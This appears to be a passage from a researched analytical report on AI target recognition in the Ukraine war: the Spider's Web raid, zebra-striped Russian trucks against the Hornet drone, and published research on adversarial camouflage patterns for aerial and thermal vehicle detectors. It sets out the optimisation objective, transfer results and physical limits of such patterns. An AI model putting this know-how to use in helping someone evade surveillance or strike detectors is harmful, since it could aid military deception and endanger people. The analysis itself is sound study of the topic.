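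### Pilots, AI and museum aircraft

Pilots controlled the drones remotely through Russian mobile phone networks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, kept the drones stable when the connection lagged. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, Vasyl Maliuk, then head of the agency, said the best drone operators from its special operations centre had gathered at a control point for the attack.

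The SBU says it combined manual control with AI. Some drones that lost their signal switched to AI and followed a planned route, and the warhead went off automatically on contact with the target. Neither function requires software to recognise an aircraft, because a drone can follow a route using its estimated position and a simple switch can detect contact.

CSIS thinks machine vision probably helped pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but says nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. CEPA, another Washington think tank, thinks such help is possible but found no direct evidence of it. In two clips described by the BBC, a drone carefully positions itself on the wing of a Tu-95 beside a fuel tank, something a skilled pilot could do without AI.

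The best-known claim about AI in the raid is that Ukraine trained it on old Soviet bombers in a museum in Poltava. The Ukrainian Week attributes this to the online outlet Clash Report, which wrote that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned the bombers the previous year and taught an AI system to recognise such aircraft and dive on them. Litnarovych repeats Clash Report's claim in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How*. The SBU, which ran the raid, is a separate agency from military intelligence, and its statement about its use of AI doesn't mention the museum.

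CSIS also reports the museum training and points to SBU photographs with weak points marked on the aircraft. But those markings would have been just as useful for briefing human pilots. CFR, a US think tank, refers only to "reports" about the algorithms' training, and notes that the AI in such drones often consists of simple algorithms trained on very specific data.

If the claim is true, tyres could still have caused a distribution shift, since the museum's bombers presumably had no tyres on their wings. But satellite images of the tyres had been public for almost two years, so Ukrainian developers had time to deal with that, and a few people could have laid tyres on a museum aircraft in an afternoon.

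### What the raid can show about tyres

The raid shows that tyres don't reliably protect an aircraft from a drone with a human pilot. A person watching the video can recognise a bomber under tyres and steer towards a bare part of it. According to Maliuk, each drone carried two 800-gram charges designed to burn through the fuselage and explode inside. Tyres might weaken a charge that went off on top of them, but they evidently didn't save the An-12.

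The raid can't show whether tyres confuse a detector or an image-matching missile, because there is no confirmed case of either having to recognise a tyre-covered aircraft in it. The drones also approached from nearby at low height, while Moore was talking about planes seen from above. A model that fails when a bomber appears small in a satellite image may work well when the aircraft fills the frame.

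Comparing losses among covered and bare aircraft wouldn't settle the question either, because the pilots chose what to attack and may have preferred armed and fuelled bombers, with or without tyres. The SBU also edited the footage, so it isn't a representative sample of the attacks. Better evidence would be a recording from a drone that lost its signal, identified a tyre-covered bomber by itself and hit it, together with recordings of any drones that failed to do so.

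Missile strikes on parked aircraft could provide a more direct test of TWZ's theory. A missile destroyed two Su-34s at Russia's Marinovka airfield on 29 October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Biggest Losses Since Operation Spiderweb* (2026). To learn anything about tyres from that strike, an analyst would need to know whether the aircraft had tyres laid on top and whether the missile used image matching or flew to stored coordinates.

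## Zebra-striped trucks and the Hornet drone

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted with bold stripes began to appear on social media. Russian bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to recognise targets, especially the American-made Hornet. The stripes stay on while a truck is moving, unlike the tyres laid on parked bombers, so any protection they give would last along the whole supply road.

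### The trucks and the roads they use

The painted vehicles are Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes one pattern of roughly straight stripes and another of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. Crews may simply have brushed white paint over the usual dark green on some trucks. Only a handful of pictures have appeared, and nobody outside the Russian army knows how many trucks have been painted.

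The claim that the stripes are meant to counter the Hornet comes from bloggers and news sites. For example, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) reported on 31 May that a striped KamAZ was adapted to counter the drone's optics. The Russian military does not seem to have confirmed this, but the timing is consistent with it.

Ukraine began a concentrated campaign against Russian supply trucks in early April, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026). The monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. Many were on the R-280, a highway linking Rostov-on-Don in Russia with occupied Crimea. On 21 May the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson Oblast restricted non-essential traffic on the highway. Six days later Ukraine's defence minister announced the Logistical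 Lockdown programme, with 5 billion hryvnias ($113 million) for the most effective units. The first striped trucks appeared that same week.

### Where the Hornet uses recognition, and where a person decides

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan, two cameras and a 4.5 kg payload. It costs about $6,000 and can hit a target at 200 km/h, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and financed its maker, Perennial Autonomy.

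An anonymous drone officer in the Azov Corps gives the best public account of how Ukraine uses the Hornet in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026). The standard Hornet reaches 50 km. Azov changed the engine and added Starlink satellite links, and its modified drones reach up to 250 km. Each unit sends drones "in hunting mode" along its assigned section of road to look for the vehicles and cargoes that intelligence has prioritized.

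| Stage | What the software does | Where a person decides | What stripes could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the road | Looks for vehicles and marks them | Planners choose the road and the priorities | The software may miss the truck |
| Choosing a target | Presents the vehicles it has marked | The operator confirms, changes or rejects the choice | Little, if the operator is watching the video |
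| Final dive | Follows the chosen vehicle and steers | The operator has already decided | Probably little |
| Attack without an operator | Finds, chooses and follows the target | Nobody decides during the attack | A miss may save the truck |

The last row is technically possible but against Azov's policy. The officer told Altman that the drone can recognise the type of target and attack it without an operator, but that a person "usually" takes the final decision. But a spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation programme, told the broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that strikes are "always authorized by a human".

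George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the Hornet can recognise and select a truck even when it has lost contact with its pilot. He added that the exact role of AI remained unclear, and Perennial Autonomy declined to comment to France 24. It is therefore unclear whether a Hornet that loses its link before the operator has picked a target would fly on or choose one itself.

Stripes are most likely to work while the drone is searching for targets, and Newdick assumes the Russians think so too. Stripes should make little difference to lock-on, unless the drone checks the target's identity again during the dive and breaks off if the score is too low. There is no public information on whether the Hornet does this.

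A missed truck matters more when the operator is watching the video less closely. The onboard software can let one person supervise several drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. An operator with one video feed would notice a striped truck even without a square drawn around it by the software, but an operator with six feeds probably looks mainly at the squares. At 200 km/h a drone covers a kilometre in 18 seconds, so it may pass a truck that has no square before anyone looks.

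### What dazzle paint did in 1917

The stripes closely resemble dazzle paint, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines, but dazzle paint had a different purpose. A submariner had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived, so he needed the ship's range, speed and heading. He estimated these from cues such as the height of the mast and the angle of the bow, according to Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Dazzle paint made those cues harder to read but did not hide the ship.

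A small error in judging a ship's speed was enough to make a torpedo miss. A torpedo travelling at 36 knots takes about 55 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a ship crossing its path at 12 knots moves about 340 metres in that time. If the submariner estimated the ship's speed at 9 knots, he would aim about 85 metres too far back and miss a 120-metre ship.

A Hornet needs no such prediction, because it can correct its course with every new frame if a truck speeds up or turns. Stripes that made the truck's speed or heading hard to judge would therefore do very little to protect it. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express raised roughly this objection on 30 May, arguing that recognition software doesn't rely on the measurements that dazzle paint was made to spoil.

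That is correct, but the paint could still defeat a detector in another way. The hope in 2026 is that the software won't register a truck at all, whereas the submariner in 1917 recognized the ship but misjudged its movement.

Dazzle paint had a mixed record even on ships. Painted ships were easier to see and came under attack more often, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026).

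### Humphreys's argument

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they look different from those in the detector's training images. In the same article, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy listed colours and patterns among the features a detector learns. Nearly all pictures of Russian trucks show dark green vehicles, some with the letter Z on them, so green paint and the Z are probably among the features the detector has learned.

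Stripes remove those cues and add misleading ones. The edge of a white stripe is often stronger than the edge between cab and cargo bed, and white paint across a tyre interrupts the dark circle that marks a wheel. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model that depends on a few specific features can fail when something disturbs them, even if the rest of the object is in plain view.

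Humphreys was reasoning from how such models work and gave no test result for striped trucks. The effect may also be modest, because a striped truck keeps its outline, size, shadow and place on a road. In the Dutch camouflage test, covers that left a vehicle's contours visible appeared to reduce detection less than branches or nets did, although those covers, unlike stripes, did not add false edges.

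The stripes also become harder to see with distance. If they are 30 cm wide and the drone's camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,280 pixels, each pixel covers about 18 cm at 200 metres, so the stripes show. At 500 metres each pixel covers 45 cm, and the white and green mostly blend into a pale grey. The truck would then appear as a light-coloured vehicle about 16 pixels long. A detector might find it without difficulty but label it civilian, because pale trucks are common in ordinary traffic. On a road that civilians also use, that label could protect a Russian driver as well as a missed detection would. This is an inference, and the drone's actual camera may have quite different specifications.

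Two Majors, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, ran the closest thing to a public test. It showed the camouflage to three commercial AI systems, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three identified both the truck and its camouflage, according to Charter 97. The channel concluded that the paint would not help in practice.

Those systems are much larger than anything a $6,000 drone can carry, and they presumably worked from a clear photograph and a question that prompted them to look for something. The Hornet's software has to pick the truck out of moving video on a small onboard processor. But the result shows that the stripes leave enough information in the picture to identify a truck. Any weakness the paint exploits is therefore in the smaller model's training or capacity, and better training might fix it.

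### What a lower score does

Suppose a detector gives an ordinary KamAZ truck a confidence score of 0.85 and the same truck with stripes a score of 0.35. If the threshold is 0.5, the software marks the ordinary truck and discards the detection of the striped one.

The developers could lower the threshold to 0.3 to detect the striped truck, but the system would then also flag every shed, hay bale and civilian lorry that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The table is based on a hypothetical batch of video containing 100 military trucks, in which every plain truck scores 0.85 and every striped one scores 0.35. Among the other objects in the video, 10 score above 0.5 and 90 score above 0.3.

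| Striped trucks out of 100 | Threshold | Trucks found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 90 | 100% | 53% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 100 | 90 | 100% | 53% |

When only 10 trucks have stripes, the lower threshold finds 10 more trucks but adds 80 false alarms, or eight per truck. When 50 have them, it finds 50 more trucks with the same 80 false alarms, or fewer than two per truck. A Ukrainian unit might therefore sensibly ignore the striped trucks and hunt the others while the paint is rare. A lower threshold would become more worthwhile as Russia painted more trucks.

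The harm from a false alarm depends on whether an operator checks it. An operator can dismiss a hay bale in a couple of seconds, but a drone attacking without an operator would be wasted on the bale or, much worse, hit a civilian lorry.

Real scores also vary from frame to frame. If the striped truck's score averaged 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 7% of frames would still exceed 0.5. Software that raises an alert after a single frame above 0.5 would probably find the truck soon, but software that waits for several such frames in a row to avoid false alarms probably wouldn't.

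### Conspicuous to people, less so to thermal cameras

A striped truck is much easier for a person to see than a green one. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert and defence company executive, told 24 Kanal that the pattern stands out very clearly against summer greenery. The Russian blogger Kirill Fedorov doubted that it was any use against a manually controlled drone. Newdick thinks the paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera.

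A drone's software is arguably most likely to search without an operator watching over supply roads 100 km behind the front, where there is no Ukrainian observer on the ground and jamming may cut the video link. But Azov added satellite links to keep the connection at long range, and Humphreys's laboratory noted in July that people still fly these drones remotely. If an operator usually watches the video, the stripes may do more harm than good. They would become more useful as operators left more of the search to software.

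Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the paint altogether, saying his drones would hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos" (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026). His view carries some weight because he knows how his crews find trucks. However, he was speaking on 3 June, only days after the first photographs, and a commander would be unlikely to say on army television that the enemy's paint was working.

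Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the Russians' striped paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat, because it doesn't change how the vehicle looks in infrared. At night this is almost exactly right. White and green paint have much the same emissivity, so stripes at the same temperature look alike to a thermal camera, and the engine still shows up as hot.

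In strong sunlight, the stripes might show up in a thermal image. White paint could absorb 500 watts per square metre less than dark green. If a moving truck loses 50 watts per square metre for each degree above air temperature, its white stripes would be about 10 °C cooler than the green ones. A thermal detector trained on evenly warm trucks could then have the same kind of problem as a daylight detector, because the striped pattern would be unfamiliar. Dust and mud would reduce the temperature difference. Nobody seems to have published a thermal image of a striped truck in the sun.

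How well the stripes work would also depend on whether the drone's software uses ordinary or thermal video. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, said in an article reprinted by Modern Ghana that much would depend on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the Russians use thermal camouflage as well as paint. Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both kinds of camera, but it isn't clear whether the Hornet's recognition software works on thermal video.

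### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its models. He thinks retraining takes thousands of pictures, which could be slow to collect while striped trucks are rare. If each pass over a striped truck gives 20 usefully different frames, collecting 3,000 pictures would take 150 passes. Developers could speed this up by using edited photographs, as in the Dutch camouflage study.

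Humphreys says that if developers retrain the AI on one pattern, the Russians can change it, and "the cycle starts again". This may already have begun, since the swirls appeared within days of the first zebra stripes. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be for developers to overcome endless new patterns.

The cycle may favour Ukraine more than that suggests. A new pattern protects only the trucks painted with it, while a retrained model can go to every compatible drone as a software update. Developers could also train a detector on many random patterns at once. As with tyres on bombers, the detector could learn to ignore them, and each new design would then help the Russians less than the last. But a small model on a cheap drone may not be able to learn so much variety without getting worse at something else.

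Retraining could even make the painted trucks easier to target. Khrapchynskyi argues that once the pattern is in the database, it becomes a good cue for guiding drones to the truck. Newdick similarly argues that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so a drone could treat anything with the pattern as hostile. This would be very useful on a road with mixed traffic, because telling a military truck from a civilian one is normally harder than finding a truck.

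Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. The Russians could encourage such errors by painting stripes on wrecks, cheap dummies or worn-out vans. They could also stop painting stripes on their trucks, and a detector that relies on stripes might then do worse on plain green ones. A developer can guard against that by keeping plenty of unstriped trucks in the training set.

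Ukraine has kept its response to the stripes secret. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but he would not discuss specifics. It is unclear from his statement whether the model needed urgent retraining or never had any trouble with the stripes.

### Strikes since the paint appeared

Russian truck losses kept rising after May. Clément Molin, a mapper who counts only strikes confirmed on video, found 600 cargo trucks damaged or destroyed in June and another 240 in the first week of July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss*. The daily average rose from 20 to 34. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 13,998 Russian vehicles of all types destroyed or disabled in July, the highest monthly figure of the war, according to Euromaidan Press' *28 tanks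 in single day*.

Strikes on one important road, the M-14 highway, fell in July, contrary to the trend elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026) found evidence of at least four strikes there between 1 and 20 July, after weeks of heavy attacks in May and June. A Kremlin-affiliated blogger attributed the fall to drivers avoiding the road.

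Neither trend is useful for judging whether the paint works. If 5% of Russian trucks had stripes that made them completely invisible to every drone, hits would fall by about 5%. A 70% rise from one month to the next would easily hide that drop. The totals also cover many kinds of drone, including FPVs whose pilots find their own targets.

Measuring the effect of the stripes would require separate figures for striped and plain trucks, and none had been published by early December 2026. Published videos can't provide those figures because they mostly show hits.

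Either army could better test whether the stripes work by driving a striped truck and a plain one along the same road under the same drone and comparing their recognition scores. Ukraine has the drones to do this. Russia may be able to do part of it, because a volunteer group that trains Russian drone operators has taken apart a downed Hornet and written a 100-page report on its components, according to Modern Ghana. If the group also recovered a working copy of the recognition model, Russian engineers could test patterns on it before painting more trucks.

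## Patterns computed to defeat a detector

Russian crews seem to have chosen the stripes on their trucks by eye. A computer can instead search for the pattern that most lowers a particular detector's score. The result, called an adversarial pattern, often looks like a jumble of colours to a person.

The search proceeds by small corrections. Software puts a trial pattern on pictures of vehicles, measures the detector's score and adjusts the pattern to lower it, typically thousands of times. Most versions of the method share roughly this objective:

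p* = arg min over p of { E[S(x, t, p)] + λR(p) }

Here p is the pattern, x is a picture of a vehicle, and t is the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light. S is the detector's score for the vehicle when it carries the pattern, and E is the average of that score over many pictures and conditions. R is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce or detail too fine for a camera to resolve, and λ is its weight. "Arg min" means the pattern that makes the total smallest.

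In one test, a computed pattern hid vehicles from a detector far more often than plain colours did. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, compared the pattern with plain boards in five colours, but didn't test stripes. The plain boards hid vehicles 3% to 6% of the time in ordinary images and 5% to 11% in thermal ones. The computed pattern hid them 72% of the time in ordinary images and 76% in thermal ones.

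Averaging over many views makes a pattern usable outdoors but also weakens it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this in simulated aerial pictures, using a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patterns computed separately for each of 24 pictures all succeeded. A single pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded in 58% of the same pictures, and one limited to printable designs succeeded in 42%. A demonstration image may therefore show a pattern that works only on that image.

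### The 2022 study of overhead imagery

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a YOLO-type detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone, the set of civilian drone photographs. Van Etten then digitally pasted 24 computed patterns onto the vehicles in the test images, without printing any of them.

The study scored the detector by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which combines precision P and recall R in one number from 0 to 1. Without patterns, the detector averaged 0.55 over the four classes, from 0.43 for trucks to 0.72 for cars. With patterns, it averaged 0.38, and the most effective pattern lowered the score to 0.25. Larger and more opaque patterns worked better. Some of the drop probably came from covering part of the vehicle, but the study can't show how much because it didn't test random patterns of the same size.

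Van Etten also trained a second detector to find the patterns themselves, using ten of the 24 as examples. Its F1 averaged 0.68 over all 24, so the patterns were easier to find than the bare vehicles. Patterns from earlier research were even easier to find. A detector trained on ten of them had an F1 of 0.999 in satellite images. An army could run a pattern detector alongside its ordinary one and treat any hit as a sign that the enemy is hiding something valuable.

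Two black-and-white patterns were exceptions. The pattern detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while the vehicle detector's score fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspected the pattern detector missed them because they looked so different from its ten training examples. If so, a new design could go unrecognized until the other side collects pictures of it, much like a new decoy.

Van Etten also suggested testing the reverse, a pattern in an empty field that makes a detector report a full car park. Such a pattern could be a very cheap decoy, at least against software.

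### Printed patterns on cars and clothing

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the most relevant outdoor results for vehicles. The printed pattern, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on a car's roof. Cameras filmed a street from about 40 metres up, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 metres. The attackers had full access to the target detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. The paper's table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the filming may be older than the paper.

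On the street, the roof pattern cut the detector's average score to 20–34% of normal. In the car park, the score fell to 21% of normal for a shaded car but only to 51% and 75% for sunlit ones. If the normal score were 0.9 and the confidence threshold 0.5, the street cars would score 0.31 or lower and the detector would not report them. It would still report the sunlit car at 75% of normal, which would score about 0.67.

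In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked better than the roof pattern, lowering the score by 86% compared with 73%. The strips did worse outdoors, leaving 43% and 75% of the normal score. Woo and Lee think this is because the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while the roof pattern stays in place. Strips on the ground would also be no use to a moving truck.

In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 20, and a computed one lowered it to 6. Just covering the roof, without optimising the pattern, therefore produced almost three-quarters of the drop.

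Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed pattern with an ordinary printed design of the same size. In simulated aerial images, their two-metre patterns hid vehicles from four detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the ordinary design did. They then put printed patterns on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying at about 21 to 49 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 patterned photographs. With so few photographs, the patterns' true rate of hiding a vehicle could be as high as 13%.

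These results are compatible with the street test. The pattern on the model vehicles had to attack two AI models at once, use only colours that one printer could reproduce and look like an ordinary cargo design. Shrestha and colleagues also counted vehicles that the detector lost, whereas a score can fall a long way without the detector losing the vehicle.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but this result is harder to judge because it comes from a small number of photographs of an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car set against projected scenes.

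In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern and penalised colours that strayed from common military schemes, so it should be less conspicuous to people than most adversarial patterns. In digital tests, it hid people 93% of the time from the detector it was designed to defeat. One person then wore it as a shirt and trousers while a drone filmed from changing angles and distances, and the researchers report that it remained effective against several detectors. The training simulated a camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern may be much less effective against a reconnaissance drone overhead, which sees mainly the head and shoulders.

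### Patterns that also work in infrared

Adding a thermal camera used to be a strong defence against printed patterns, because ordinary ink barely changes a thermal image in the shade or at night. Long and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, computed a coloured pattern designed to mislead a thermal detector too. Its dark areas absorb more sunlight than its pale ones, which creates warm and cool patches. They printed the pattern on a 1.2-metre foam board for a car's roof.

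The paper reports that, in flights using drones with both kinds of camera, the board worked from about 10 to 100 metres away and from every side of the car, provided the board was no more than 50 to 60 degrees from facing the camera. The evidence is mostly example pictures, and the paper gives no success rate for the flights.

The pattern needs the sun. After dark it would fade from the thermal image, just as the stripes on a truck do.

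In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) combined materials with different emissivities to try to make the pattern's contrast independent of sunlight. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, their patterns hid 54% to 59% of vehicles, depending on the detector.

The paper's simulation leaves out reflected radiation. Shiny metal, like a foil blanket, looks cold mainly when it reflects a clear sky, so much of the pattern would vanish under trees or low cloud. The paper reports no outdoor test that could settle this.

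The highest success rate in physical infrared tests is 92.59%, which *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports for a cold patch against pedestrian detectors. A soldier's patch would have to stay cold near a warm body, a problem thermal capes already have. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch that could adapt to the scene by using an electrical signal to change the emissivity of its materials, but this would require much more equipment than paint.

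### Attacking a model the designer doesn't have

An army will rarely have a copy of the enemy's current detector. It can compute a pattern against a substitute, such as a free YOLO model, and hope the pattern also works on the real one. Researchers call this transfer. Huang and colleagues measured transfer on drone images with simulated patterns. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that each pattern hid.

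| Pattern computed against | Tested on YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 38.9 | 55.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 60.3 | 81.7 | 36.3 | 49.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 62.2 | 57.1 | 73.6 | 59.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56.7 | 62.7 | 37.8 | 64.1 |

Random patterns hid only 2% to 11% of vehicles in the same images, so patterns computed against one model clearly also work against others. They work least well against YOLOv11, the newest of these models, where they were only about half as effective as patterns computed against YOLOv11 itself.

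It is also hard to predict how well a pattern computed against one detector will work against another. The clothing pattern that Yan and colleagues computed against Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv9 56% of the time, but the one they computed against YOLOv8, which is more closely related to YOLOv9, hid them only 14% of the time.

These figures probably overstate what an army could expect. Long and colleagues trained all their target detectors on the same two sets of images, and Huang's team followed their procedure. Detectors trained on the same images tend to rely on similar features. Ukraine also trains its detectors on war footage that Russia doesn't have.

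If Russia recovered a model from a downed drone, it could compute patterns to defeat that model until Ukraine updated it, and the patterns might still partly work after the update. Russia could not get Avengers this way, because that system runs on servers.

### Distance, angle and dirt

Distance severely limits these patterns. The outdoor vehicle tests took place within about 100 metres. At 100 metres, a 1.2-metre board would be about 14 pixels wide through the 32-degree thermal lens described earlier. At 1 km it would be little more than one pixel wide, so the pattern would blur into a single shade. Shrestha and colleagues found that success against their pixel-labelling model in near-vertical views fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

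A computed pattern is therefore likely to work best late in an attack, when a strike drone may already have locked on. At long range, a longer lens would put more pixels on the pattern, but it would also give the detector more detail of the rest of the vehicle.

A coarser design would survive blurring better, but it leaves the optimiser fewer possible patterns to choose from. When Woo and Lee forced one of their patterns to be very smooth, its effect on the detector's score fell from about 80% to 47%.

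Viewing angle matters for a similar reason. From an FPV drone approaching at 10 degrees above the horizontal, a flat board on the roof appears at about 17% of its true depth, so 1.2 metres looks like about 21 centimetres. Patterns on the vehicle's sides could help. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests vehicle camouflage in a driving simulator from all around the car, at camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees. That range covers most FPV approaches but not a view from straight above.

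Changes in light seem to matter less than distance or angle. Success against the pixel-labelling model varied only between 11% and 17% from morning to evening. Direct sun may still matter, though, as results were poor on sunlit cars in the car park, perhaps because the coated paper reflected glare.

When Woo and Lee added artificial fog, rain and snow to the search for a roof pattern, the resulting pattern lowered the detector's score by 54% instead of 73%, but lowered its mean average precision (mAP) slightly more. Only the first measure supports their conclusion that weather training is unnecessary.

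Researchers have studied mud and wear far less, and the published drone tests appear to have used fresh prints. Van Etten found that more transparent patterns work less well, and dust may have a similar effect because a film of it would mute the colours in much the same way. Coated paper also wouldn't last long on a truck in the Ukrainian autumn.

Video also gives the detector repeated chances, and a drone that circles will eventually see the pattern from a less favourable angle.

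Research since 2022 has made the most progress on transfer and on attacking ordinary and thermal cameras together. It has also produced patterns that work from a wider range of views. These advances don't increase the number of pixels a distant truck occupies in the video. A drone that also measures polarisation, like the one from Fuzhou, would add a signal that these patterns don't address.

It is less clear whether the patterns have become easier to detect. Woo and Lee recommend looking for abnormal patches on vehicles and for detections that flicker from frame to frame, but they tested neither method. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that smoother, printable patterns might be harder for some defences to detect, but they didn't test this either.

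### No confirmed use in Ukraine

No public report seems to confirm that either army has used a computed pattern in Ukraine. This is weak evidence that none exists, because an army would have good reason to keep such a pattern secret, and a pattern in ordinary military colours could pass for standard camouflage in a photograph.

The striped trucks don't count as an example because nobody has shown that Russia computed the stripes to defeat a detector. Experts who spoke to RFE/RL attributed the stripes' effect to unfamiliar paint, which can be applied without access to any model. The stripes also vary from truck to truck.

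A computed pattern usually needs more careful copying. Shrestha and colleagues computed patterns from three palettes that differed in hue but had the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation. The patterns' success rates against the pixel-labelling model ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. A computed pattern can use only black and white paint, though, as Van Etten's two hardest patterns to detect did.

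To test whether the pattern on a captured Russian truck was computed to defeat a detector, Ukraine could compare it with random stripes of the same width and contrast. If the pattern lowered one detector's score much more than the random stripes did, someone had probably computed it against that detector or a similar one.
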